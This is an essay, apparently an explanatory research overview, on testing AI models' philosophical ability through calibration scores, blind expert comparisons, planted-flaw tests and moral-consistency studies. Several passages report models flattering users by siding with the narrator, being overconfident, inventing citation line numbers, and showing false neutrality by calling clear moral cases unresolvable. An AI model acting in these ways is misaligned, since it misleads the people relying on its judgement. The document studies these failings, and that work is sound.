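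In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares the process to the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student. The journal listed Goldstein as the only author and mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements.

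Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal banned AI-authored content later that month, so nobody can openly repeat the experiment there. The experiment is good evidence that a model can do most of the writing for a publishable paper, but weaker evidence that it can do most of the philosophy, because Goldstein chose what to argue and which of Claude's arguments to keep. Those choices may account for much of the paper's quality. A fairer test would give Claude only the thesis and count every failed attempt.

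### What a failure to tell them apart shows

If experts can't distinguish a model's philosophy from a professional's, the model may reason as well as the professional, it may only be good at imitation, or the experts may be bad at judging philosophy in general.

The Dennett experiment is the best evidence that imitation can be enough to pass such a test, which is why passing proves so little about competence. Suppose a system that reasons as well as professionals would pass 95% of the time, and one that merely imitates them would pass 70% of the time. Someone who initially considers the two equally likely should raise the probability of real competence only to 58% after a pass (0.95/1.65), but lower it to 14% after a failure (0.05/0.35). So we learned more from the early tests in which experts could easily spot the machine than from today's tests in which they can't.

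There is also evidence that experts judge less reliably than they would like to think. Commenting on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham describes marking short answers to one question in 49 ethics exams and then having Claude mark them. Braham reports that Claude did better, and admits to having missed things, been lenient towards neat handwriting, and gone through runs of harshness and generosity. Marking exams is dull, and a referee with one paper to read should be more careful, but Cooper and colleagues' raters still disagreed widely about the critique on poverty and freedom after hours of discussion.

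Experts may also fail to notice AI writing because they aren't looking for it. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a PhD student who at first appreciated two referee reports on a paper and only later suspected AI use. Another commenter used to assume that a difficult passage by a human author would make sense with enough effort, but doesn't know whether effort will help with a difficult passage by Claude. If readers trust human authors in this way, they will extend the same trust to the machine in a blind test.

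Meng and colleagues' results are some evidence against the view that experts can't judge philosophical answers at all. Their raters scored GPT-3.5 well below the professors in 2023, so they could tell a weaker answer from a stronger one at least some of the time. The steady rise in scores after that could mean that the models really improved, or that they became more fluent and fluency raised every score. The averages alone can't show which explanation is right, though the fluency explanation fits slightly better with a lead that is largest for coherence and smallest for originality.

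Guessing who wrote a paper is a separate skill from judging it. MELD identifies AI writing from patterns in the text without evaluating the arguments. A detector can therefore flag a paper that contains a devastating objection and pass one that rests on an equivocation. A reader who shares Strohmaier's dislike of AI prose could identify every AI paper and still prefer those papers for their counterexamples.

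### Looking for planted flaws

In a better test, experts would look for mistakes. Researchers could collect ten papers by professionals and ten by a model on similar topics, and have other philosophers plant two flaws in each. These philosophers might use "free" in two senses within one argument, drop a qualification that a later step depends on, or credit a cited author with a view that the author rejects. The experts would not know who wrote the papers or how many flaws to expect.

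Software testers use the same trick to estimate how many bugs a program still contains. The share of planted flaws that the experts find shows how good they are at finding flaws in general. They will also report some that nobody planted, and a separate panel can decide which of these are real. Then

estimated real flaws = real flaws found × (flaws planted / planted flaws found).

Suppose the experts find 15 of the 20 planted flaws in each set of papers, along with 12 real flaws in the model's papers and 6 in the professionals'. Since they caught three quarters of the planted flaws, the estimated totals of real flaws are 16 and 8. The model's papers would then have twice as many flaws as the professionals', which would suggest imitation even if nobody could tell the two sets apart in normal reading. If the experts instead found 6 real flaws in each set, the model would have matched the professionals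 in this respect. If they found only 4 of the 20 planted flaws, they would be poor at detecting flaws, and their failure to tell the papers apart would be almost worthless as evidence about the model.

Researchers should also count how often experts object to passages that the panel considers sound, because an expert who objects too readily will find most of the planted flaws. Comparing how often this happens with human and AI papers would show whether the experts had guessed which papers were written by AI and were judging them more harshly.

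The calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones, but planted ones are probably easier. Someone who inserts a mistake into a finished argument often leaves signs of the change, whereas a mistake that misled the author may also mislead the reader. If so, the estimates are too low for both sets of papers. They would be especially low for the model's papers if models make mistakes that sound unusually natural. Researchers could reduce the problem by planting flaws that real authors have made, such as those later identified in published replies.

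The panel would also have to agree on what counts as a flaw, which is easy for an equivocation but hard for a controversial premise. The test therefore suits the parts of philosophy where criticism is fairly objective. A paper can also be free of flaws and still not be worth reading. Claude's third proof for Dickens, for example, was apparently correct but added nothing new. Someone still has to judge whether a paper matters, as the judges of the *AI Philosophy Competition* must before they announce their results in January 2027.

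Another check would let the experts question the author. An expert would write their strongest objection to a paper, the professional or the model would reply, and the exchange would continue for several rounds. A system that has only learned what good papers look like should give worse replies as the objections move away from its training text. The participant who pressed a model about free will was doing an informal version of this.

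### Whether authorship is evidence of quality

Jonathan Weisberg claims that AI, with a little human guidance, can produce in a few hours the kind of paper that makes up 95% of published philosophy. P.D. Magnus, who quotes the claim in *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026) on his blog News For Wombats, calls it hyperbole.

If Weisberg is right, there is little or no gap between AI and the typical published philosopher. There could still be a large gap between AI and the philosophers who write the other 5% of papers, which presumably include most of the ones people remember. Much also depends on what counts as "little human guidance". Goldstein gave considerably more than a little. Rejecting four bad ideas and telling the model to develop the fifth may take only a minute, but it requires judgement that a philosopher spends years acquiring.

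Magnus objects that a significant part of philosophy is about its own history. Philosophers look at what Descartes wrote to understand his position, but language models reproduce the general patterns of their training text instead of preserving exact originals. One commenter on Daily Nous reported that Claude attributed a couplet from a famous epic to several wrong sources, then made up the line numbers after the commenter named the right poem. Magnus allows that there may be a way around the problem. It looks like one of the easier ones to solve, since a program can check whether a quotation appears in a text, though whether an interpretation of the quotation is fair remains a matter of judgement.

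In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. Most people would say that a journal should publish it, so apparently it doesn't matter how a good paper came about. The argument assumes that the paper is excellent, but referees can't assume that.

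Leiter Reports (2026) published a complaint about philosophers who make a similar argument, asking whether anyone would care how researchers discovered a cure for cancer if it worked. The comparison fails because a clinical trial can show that a cure works, whoever found it. Philosophers have nothing like a trial, so they have more reason to use whatever indirect evidence they can get.

Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped to run the Dennett experiment, considers authorship one such piece of evidence. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, he argues that expert authorship gives readers some reason to think a text's view is worth considering, and a better reason than if a language model had produced the same words. Readers have limited time and can't check every detail outside their own specialities. He thinks that experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have, and that approving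 a model's sentence takes much less thought than writing one. He therefore wants journals to reject AI-written submissions, though he doesn't oppose all use of AI in writing.

Dale Miller replied that knowing who wrote an unpublished paper helps readers decide whether to read it, but matters much less once a journal like *Ethics* has accepted it. Another commenter answered that published papers vary enormously in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic for longer than any referee.

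How much authorship still matters after publication depends on how good the referees are. Suppose that 30% of papers by experts are worth reading, but only 5% of papers by AI. If referees accept 80% of the good papers and 10% of the bad ones, then 77% of the accepted human papers are worth reading, compared with 30% of the accepted AI papers. If they accept only 1% of the bad ones, the figures rise to 97% and 81%. So Miller is nearly right if refereeing is excellent, but Schwitzgebel is right if it is mediocre. The evidence about expert judgement so far favours Schwitzgebel.

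However, his argument depends on AI papers being worse on average, so it can't be evidence that they are. If models improved until 60% of their papers were worth reading, then by the same reasoning, readers should prefer AI papers to human ones. Some commenters think he already underrates the best models.

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's choice of words, but he also points out that journals have no public way to verify who wrote a paper. A rule requiring human authorship would rely on pledges and editors' hunches, and would favour authors whom editors already trust. Detectors like MELD help somewhat, but a false alarm rate of 1% is high for accusing individuals. At that rate, a journal that received 1,000 papers written entirely by humans would wrongly suspect about ten authors.

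Eva and colleagues propose that journals openly accept AI papers, provided each has at least one human sponsor. The sponsor would read the paper, check the citations and vouch for its quality, and journals would limit how many papers anyone could sponsor. In the example above, if sponsors were as discerning as the weaker referees, about 30% of the AI papers they submitted would be worth reading, the same as for human papers. Readers could then no longer infer anything about a paper's quality from whether a human or an AI wrote it. But a sponsor who supplied the thesis and likes the result may not be that discerning, and Schwitzgebel's warning about how easy it is to accept a finished text uncritically applies to sponsors too.

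## Confidence on questions with no settled answer

Readers who can't check every step of a philosophical argument often go by how sure its author sounds. That is reasonable only if the author is usually right when sounding sure. An AI system that meets this standard in mathematics might sound just as sure about ethics. To find out whether that confidence is justified, researchers would have to test the system without knowing the right answers.

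### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if claims made at 80% turn out to be true about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. Each outcome counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the score is the average of

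(stated probability − outcome)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose a model answers ten questions, claims to be 90% sure each time, and gets six right. Each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, and the score is the average over the ten questions, 0.33. If the model had claimed 60% for the same answers, it would have scored 0.24. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25, so the overconfident probabilities were worse than no information.

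Researchers also report the calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence and average the differences between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. In the example, the difference is 0.3 at 90% confidence and zero at 60%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not encourage a model to express uncertainty, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several documents, then tested it on six other sets of questions. Training barely changed its accuracy on these, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but raised its calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. Because 46% of its answers were wrong, a calibration error of 0.46 means it must have claimed near certainty almost every time. Its stated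 confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

On the kind of question the model had practised, its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. It also got 37% of those questions wrong, so it was claiming near certainty there too. Training made the model's confidence more justified on familiar questions but didn't make it more cautious on unfamiliar ones. Someone who expects AI to be confidently wrong about philosophy would predict this pattern, although none of these questions were philosophical.

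To fix this, Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Under the ordinary reward, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, whatever the stated confidence. Under the new one, it earns an average of −0.27 at a stated confidence of 90% and 0.09 at 30%. This cut the error on the six unfamiliar sets to 0.21, and accuracy rose slightly.

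Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. By separating the two, they matched the accuracy of ordinary training in mathematics and code, with much less overconfidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead rewards the model when a correct answer agrees with its other attempts or an incorrect answer disagrees with them. All three remedies depend on knowing which answers are correct. If a developer rewarded agreement alone on questions about free will, the model would learn to give the same answer every time.

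Language models don't seem to be inherently overconfident. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), models that have only been pretrained are mostly well calibrated when they answer immediately. If such a model gives the same answer in 70% of repeated attempts, that answer is right about 70% of the time. A version trained on preferences between pairs of answers was significantly worse calibrated. That is a bad sign for philosophy, where developers have to rely on such preferences.

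### Proving overconfidence without an answer key

A Brier score requires a known outcome, and most philosophical questions, such as whether utilitarianism is true, will never have one. There are a few exceptions in formal philosophy. Before Pawlowski's proof, for example, researchers could have asked models how likely Medvedev's logic was to be decidable, then scored their answers afterwards. But AI is already strong on questions like that, so good calibration on them would be weak evidence of good calibration in ethics.

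Contradictions between a model's answers can prove that it is overconfident even when no one knows the right answer. Suppose researchers ask thirty copies of a model what makes someone the same person over time. Ten say it is having the same living body, ten say it is psychological continuity, and ten say it is some further fact beyond both. Each copy is 90% sure that its own view is right and the other two are wrong. At most one view is true, so at most ten copies are right. The model's confidence therefore exceeds its accuracy by at least about 57 percentage points, and its Brier score is at least 0.54.

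More generally, let c be the average confidence and m the share of answers in the largest group that could all be true together. The model is then overconfident by at least c − m. If the answers split 80 to 20 between contradictory positions and average confidence is 90%, this minimum is only 10 percentage points. A low result doesn't rule out overconfidence. If all the answers agree, m is 1 and the calculation can't detect any overconfidence, even if every answer is wrong.

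Debates allow a similar calculation, because only one side can win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged sixty debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side made three speeches and privately estimated its chance of winning after each one. The two sides' estimates should have averaged 50% throughout, but they averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 37 debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75%.

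Some of the rise may come from the format. Each model gave its estimate after its own latest speech but before seeing its opponent's, though the estimate should have allowed for the opponent's speech being about as good. When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models' confidence still rose to 57.1%. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, putting their chances at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more.

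These models are now old. A debater can also win without being right, and a skilled one may have good reason to expect to win with the weaker case.

### Probabilities that add up

A model's probabilities can also conflict with each other. For example, it might give a 70% chance that free will is compatible with determinism and, a few questions later, a 60% chance that it isn't, although the two should add up to 100%. Taking 15 points off each improves the average Brier score from 0.225 to 0.2025 if the two are compatible, and from 0.325 to 0.3025 if they aren't. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability can improve them like this, whatever the truth is. Incoherence is therefore a fault, and researchers can detect it without knowing any answers.

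But a model that gives 99% to a false theory and 1% to its denial is coherent and still scores 0.98, close to the worst possible. Coherence can also be a sign of oversimplification. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), researchers had a language model impersonate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had taken a survey about whether science describes the world as it really is. The imitations expressed more coherent views than the real people did, and less support for the idea that science describes reality.

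Researchers can test whether a model's moral preferences fit any ranking. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each story violating one of seven values such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and presented every pair in both orders, which made twelve sets of choices per model. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely choices fitted a single ranking. That number fell to 8 when each of those choices had to have a probability of at least 90%.

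Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a consistent ranking of seven values only about once in 416 attempts, so something systematic was guiding the choices, though not necessarily a moral preference. If the values came in a fixed order, a model that always picked the story listed first could produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the order would reverse the ranking.

### Rewording and reordering

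Grok, xAI's model, did something close to this. At one level of severity, it ranked physical harm as the worst violation. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order within each pair, physical harm fell to second from the bottom and nearly everything else reversed too. Across the five models, swapping the order changed the results in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders at three of the six levels.

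When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, similar to most people's, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. The researchers inferred each choice from the probabilities for the model's first word, before it could reason, so the same models might do better if they could think first.

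*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Small changes to the wording altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models were given identical text twice. Telling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

If the underlying conflict stayed the same, at most one verdict in each altered pair can be right, so at least 12% of the verdicts were wrong. That assumption is questionable, because how narrators describe their own conduct may be evidence about whether they behaved badly. The instability in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), where models' answers depended on whether a question asked what someone should do or should not do, is harder to excuse. But that study had no human comparison, and people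 are also sensitive to framing.

A model can give stable answers without being thoughtful. For example, a model that had memorised "always maximise happiness" and applied it everywhere would pass any test of whether its answers change when questions are reworded.

### Response to pushback

A good philosopher decides whether to change their mind based on the objection. How often a model changes its mind when users object is therefore a poor measure of its philosophical competence. The model may never change its mind because it is stubborn, or always change it just to agree with the user, which reward models tend to encourage.

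Van Nuenen found that models blamed narrators more when they admitted to having behaved the same way before, and that attempts at self-justification often backfired, which suggests that models don't simply side with whoever is talking. But the shifts were systematic, so someone who knew about them could change a verdict without changing the facts of the dispute.

A better test would vary the quality of the objection, using the rated critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset. Researchers could ask a model how confident it is in a position, show it one critique, and ask again. Its confidence should fall noticeably after a critique with an overall rating of 0.95 and hardly at all after one rated 0.05. If it falls by 20 points both times, the model is responding to disagreement rather than to the argument.

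This would show whether a model updates in the right direction, but not whether its initial confidence was reasonable. It would also count any mistake the raters share as good judgement. And a critique can refute one argument for a position while leaving better arguments untouched, in which case a model that barely changes its confidence may be right.

### The spread of expert opinion

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked 1,785 professional philosophers up to 100 questions. On Newcomb's problem, 39% favoured taking both boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and the rest gave some other answer. A model that is 95% sure of either choice might be right, but it should have an unusually good argument, because a large share of the experts favour the other.

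Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the philosopher David Freeborn gave the survey to various leading models. They often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers, even though their developers market some of them as ideological opposites. They also tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism, whereas the most popular answer among philosophers, at 48%, was that eating meat is permissible. Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, since a model may be playing a role and its answers may shift during a conversation.

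In *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test of five older models, one model said it would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. It also said that zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness, are conceivable but impossible. Both are the most popular answers among philosophers, but 63% would divert the trolley and only 37% take that view of zombies. A user who hears both answers in the same tone can't tell that the zombie answer is much more controversial.

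Models also underestimate how much philosophers disagree. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked them to answer the survey as each person would. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, compared with 0.026 to 0.043 for the models' answers. The models overstated how many specialists hold the stereotypical views of their field. Training one small model on real survey responses helped it capture how views on different questions go together, but reduced the variance of its answers from 0.042 to 0.028.

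Part of the difference may come from the human data. The 277 philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, presumably the ones they cared about, and people with strong views vary more than people without them. The experiment also measures how models represent philosophers, which may differ from how confident the models are in their own answers.

Matching the survey is a doubtful goal. If 39% of philosophers accept a view, it doesn't follow that the view has a 39% chance of being true, and a model could reproduce the published percentages from memory without understanding the arguments. Many philosophers firmly accept one view, so their own confidence doesn't match the percentages either. An AI system that was better than people at philosophy should sometimes depart from the survey, and this test would lower its score even when it was right.

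### Training a model to argue

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. The researchers took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to check that each one, as formalised, forced a choice between two duties. They then paired each dilemma with each of five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, to make 780 exercises.

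For each exercise, a small Gemma model wrote eight arguments from the assigned framework. The same model then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and an argument won only if the model chose it both times. Training made the model more likely to write arguments like those that won most often, with an adjustment to discourage length. No person graded these arguments, but before training, the model's choices had agreed with human ratings on 78.5% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders.

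The trained model's style changed first. It used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. The researchers then compared it with the original model on tests it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
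| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less dependent on the order of the options, but its judgement didn't improve. In more than two-fifths of the personal conflicts, its verdict still favoured whichever side it was addressing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise available, which is the one the user has just supplied. The exercises may have contributed too, because they trained the model to argue from whichever framework it was given and never to question that framework.

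The gain in consistency did not extend to comparisons between human-written arguments. Reversing the order of a pair changed the trained model's preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

The researchers trained only one small model this way, and only once. Two variations of the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, produced the same split between consistency and judgement. The fable test treats one moral per story as correct, which is debatable, and the three-point drop is small. But someone who looked only at the first two rows of the table would conclude that training had made the model a better moral adviser.

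### False neutrality

A model can also fail by refusing to take a side when one side has the better argument. On questions where a careful reasoner would be right 90% of the time, stating 90% confidence would give an average Brier score of 0.09, while stating 50% would give 0.25 (lower is better). This habit is hard to detect in philosophy because a model that has it can still do well on most of the substitute tests. A model that always replied "philosophers disagree about this" would never contradict itself, change its answer after a rewording or give in to a bad objection.

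De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues produced a mild case of this without training, by showing the original Gemma model four worked examples before each question. Its verdicts changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time, and it sided with whoever told the story in 26.8% of conflicts, down from 45.3%. The examples worked better than training on both measures. But the model described 32 of 587 clear-cut moral cases as impossible to resolve, up from 5, and it accepted the user's framing in 29% of the advice posts.

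Five per cent of clear cases is a small share, and other evidence suggests that models are usually too decisive. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on moral dilemmas over which people often hesitate, such as who should receive an organ. The models almost never expressed indecision, even when the instructions explicitly allowed it. However, some of this apparent decisiveness comes from the test format. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* warns that yes-or-no questions can produce spurious endorsements, and that language models used as graders often fail to record abstentions.

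Researchers need questions on which one side clearly has the better argument to catch false neutrality. Individual steps in an argument work better for this than whole theories. Experts agreed almost completely that the objection to the first premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs fails, so a model that called the matter open would be mistaken, however modest it sounded. Survey majorities are a weaker guide, though some are large. About 80% of philosophers believe in a knowable external world, while 5% are sceptics. A model that presented the two views as evenly matched would mislead its users about the state of the debate.

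A model may also give a neutral answer because it follows a policy of not sharing its views. It may be able to judge which argument about abortion is stronger and still decline to tell a stranger. Asking it to grade each argument separately, without asking for its own view, would help to distinguish reticence from indecision.

### Whether models are confidently wrong

The models in these studies mostly gave a firm answer to whichever version of a moral question they received, and often a different firm answer to the next version. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call their trained model "decisive but pliable", which fits the evidence on moral questions better than "confidently wrong", a phrase that suggests giving the same mistaken answer however the question is asked. The overconfidence is well established, at least in older and smaller models, but the studies rarely show which of the conflicting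 answers was wrong.

Greater scale may make a model's verdicts more consistent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested a Gemma model with about 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on the human-written arguments. Where people's preferences were clearest, reversing the order changed its verdict on only 2.6% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for the small model. The larger model's advantage was mostly in consistency, since the two models agreed with people about equally often when their verdicts were stable, 80.4% of the time for the large one and 78.5% for the small one.

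If that pattern holds for stronger models, they will contradict themselves less without being right much more often, and it will become harder to prove that they are overconfident. But scores on Cooper and colleagues' rated arguments have risen steadily, which is a reason to expect judgement to improve as well. None of the studies of moral consistency tested the strongest models of late 2026 with extended reasoning, so it isn't yet clear whether those models are better calibrated about philosophy or only more consistent.

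## How a gap between philosophy and science could be measured

Scores for calibration, consistency and rated arguments describe only a model's philosophy. Measuring a gap requires comparing philosophy with science, and the two have no common unit. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.6 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. If it also scored 90 on a physics exam, it would not follow that its philosophy was 16.4 points worse than its physics, because harder exam questions could have lowered the 90.

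### Three common scales

One way to measure the gap is to rank a model among human experts in each field. If it does better than 98% of mathematicians but only 92% of philosophers, it seems to be slightly worse at philosophy than at mathematics.

Unreliable grading alone could produce this difference. Suppose expert ability follows a bell curve in both mathematics and philosophy, and the model is two standard deviations above the average in both. If the mathematics scores are exact, the model ranks above 97.7% of mathematicians. Now suppose that luck in grading adds as much variation to philosophers' scores as real differences in ability do. Their scores are then √2 times as spread out. Luck barely affects the model's score because it is averaged over many essays. That score is now only 2/√2, or about 1.41, standard deviations above the average, so the model ranks above 92.1% of philosophers.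 To correct for this, researchers would have two people grade the same essays and measure how much they disagree.

Percentiles also stop being useful at the top. Once a model is better than every mathematician, further progress in mathematics doesn't change its rank, so the gap appears to close as its philosophy improves, even if its mathematics is improving faster.

The gap could also be measured in time. Researchers could choose a level, such as that of a typical doctoral student, find the earliest model to reach it in each field, and count the months between them. Many older models are still available, so much of this could be done now. Using several levels would also show whether the delay is growing. If it were 6 months at the undergraduate level, 12 at the doctoral level and 24 at the professional level, AI would be improving more slowly at philosophy than at science, not just staying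 a fixed number of months behind. At the highest level, though, the method gives only a minimum delay. AI systems were solving mathematics problems meant for top experts by the end of 2025, so if they still can't match the best philosophers in early December 2026, the delay is at least eleven months.

Researchers could also compare models with each other by regressing their philosophy scores on their general ability. They would fit a line across many models and calculate each model's residual, which is its actual philosophy score minus the score the line predicts.

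| Model (invented) | General ability | Philosophy score | Predicted score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 31 | −1 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 37 | +3 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 43 | −3 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 49 | +1 |
| E | 80 | 51 | 55 | −4 |
| F | 90 | 52 | 61 | −9 |
| G | 90 | 60 | 61 | −1 |

The line here is 7 + 0.6 × general ability, fitted only to the four older models, A to D. The newer models E and F fall below it, F further than E, as they would if recent training had improved everything except philosophy. G is as capable as F but has no real shortfall, so a researcher would want to know how its training differed.

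Fitting the line to all seven models would hide most of this. E's residual would shrink from −4 to −0.7 and F's from −9 to −4.6, while G would seem unusually good at philosophy, at +3.4. The residuals from a line fitted this way always average zero, so if every model were equally bad at philosophy for its general ability, the method would show no gap. It can detect a change between generations or a difference between developers, but comparing models with people requires the other two scales.

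The result also depends on what "general ability" measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that a general factor extracted from many benchmarks is often a proxy for model size. A negative residual would then mean only that a model was worse at philosophy than others of its size. An index of science and engineering tests would suit this purpose better. A straight line will also mislead near the top of a test. Human disagreement limits scores on Cooper and colleagues' rated arguments to about 85, so strong models will eventually fall below the line even if they judge the arguments perfectly.

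### Planted flaws

All three scales need valid tests of philosophy. One option is to plant flaws in arguments, as in the test proposed for expert readers, and see whether models find them. Researchers would make three versions of a published argument: the original, one with a planted flaw, and one with a harmless rewording in the same place. A model would pass only if it located the flaw and raised no objection to that passage in the other two versions. Researchers would do the same with mathematical proofs and descriptions of experiments, and test human experts in each field on the same material.

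Scoring the versions together prevents a model from passing by objecting to everything. It can also reveal weaknesses that an average hides. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked who was in front of whom, then repeated the question with some facts reworded ("Bob is behind Amy"). With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, answered the original wording correctly 77.5% of the time but got both wordings right only 56.8% of the time.

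Suppose models pass 90% of the mathematics sets and mathematicians pass 75%, while models pass 60% of the philosophy sets and philosophers pass 65%. The models are 15 points ahead of the mathematicians and 5 points behind the philosophers, so the gap is 20 points. Comparing only the models' scores would give a gap of 30 points, but 10 of those points arise because the human experts also score lower on the philosophy sets.

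A model may do well on this test by comparing the changed argument with an original it has memorised, so obscure or newly written arguments are better than famous ones. The test also covers only criticism, which is probably the part of philosophy that training can most easily improve. A model could pass it and still be unable to construct a theory that merits serious discussion.

### Models trained only on old text

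A harder test is whether a model can find an argument it hasn't been told. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on English text from before 1931. They propose asking such models to come up with later inventions and discoveries, like the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

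Researchers could test whether a model trained only on text from before 1930 can rediscover Gettier's 1963 argument against defining knowledge as justified true belief. They would ask the model whether the definition is correct and have experts judge any counterexample it gives. The same model would also try to rediscover scientific results from after 1930, so its limited training data would handicap it in both fields.

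Training a model only on text from before a certain date does not guarantee that the idea is new to it. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes someone who believes that the previous prime minister's last name began with a B. The belief is true, because that prime minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but the person holds it only because they think he was Balfour. Russell denies that this is knowledge. A model trained on this passage would have much less left to discover.

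Later text also gets into the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still ended up in the model. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of another such model includes some data from after 1900. Teaching a model to converse can also introduce modern habits, because this training usually relies on a modern model. After this training, an earlier version of talkie responded in lists.

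Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions. They removed library stamps and editors' notes, and trained their model to converse on answers built almost entirely from words in the old documents. They then measured how well the model predicted descriptions of historical events, and found that it did worse on events after 1913, as it should. This is a useful check on the collection as a whole, but it can't rule out a single stray page about the argument being tested.

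These models are also weak. Luo and colleagues' model, with 7 billion parameters, got 43% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 77% for a modern model with 4 billion. Badly scanned training text is part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. If a model this weak fails to find Gettier's argument, it has probably failed to find Turing's as well, so the result can't be used to measure a gap.

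Pavel Panchekha argues that nobody at the time of the greatest scientific discoveries could have written a prompt that would lead a model to them. A modern researcher can, but only by using hindsight. In philosophy, asking a model whether a justified true belief might not be knowledge reveals most of what Gettier discovered. It would be fairer to give the model fifty definitions that philosophers accepted in 1930, many of which have survived, and ask which ones fail and why.

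More recent cutoffs would solve the problem of bad scans. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions a family of models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Scientists made many discoveries in that period, but it is harder to name philosophical arguments made then that most experts now accept.

### Questions that later got an answer

Some questions start in philosophy and end with an answer. In 1688 William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind, who knew a cube and a sphere by touch, could tell them apart by sight alone on first being able to see. Philosophers argued about it for three centuries. In 2011 researchers tested children in India who had just had their sight restored, and the children couldn't at first match what they saw to what they had felt. (Some philosophers still dispute whether the experiment settles Molyneux's question.)

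Current models can already state this result, so researchers would have to use open philosophical questions. They could record the probabilities that models and experts give now, wait for answers like Pawlowski's result about Medvedev's logic, and compare Brier scores. They would do the same for open scientific questions.

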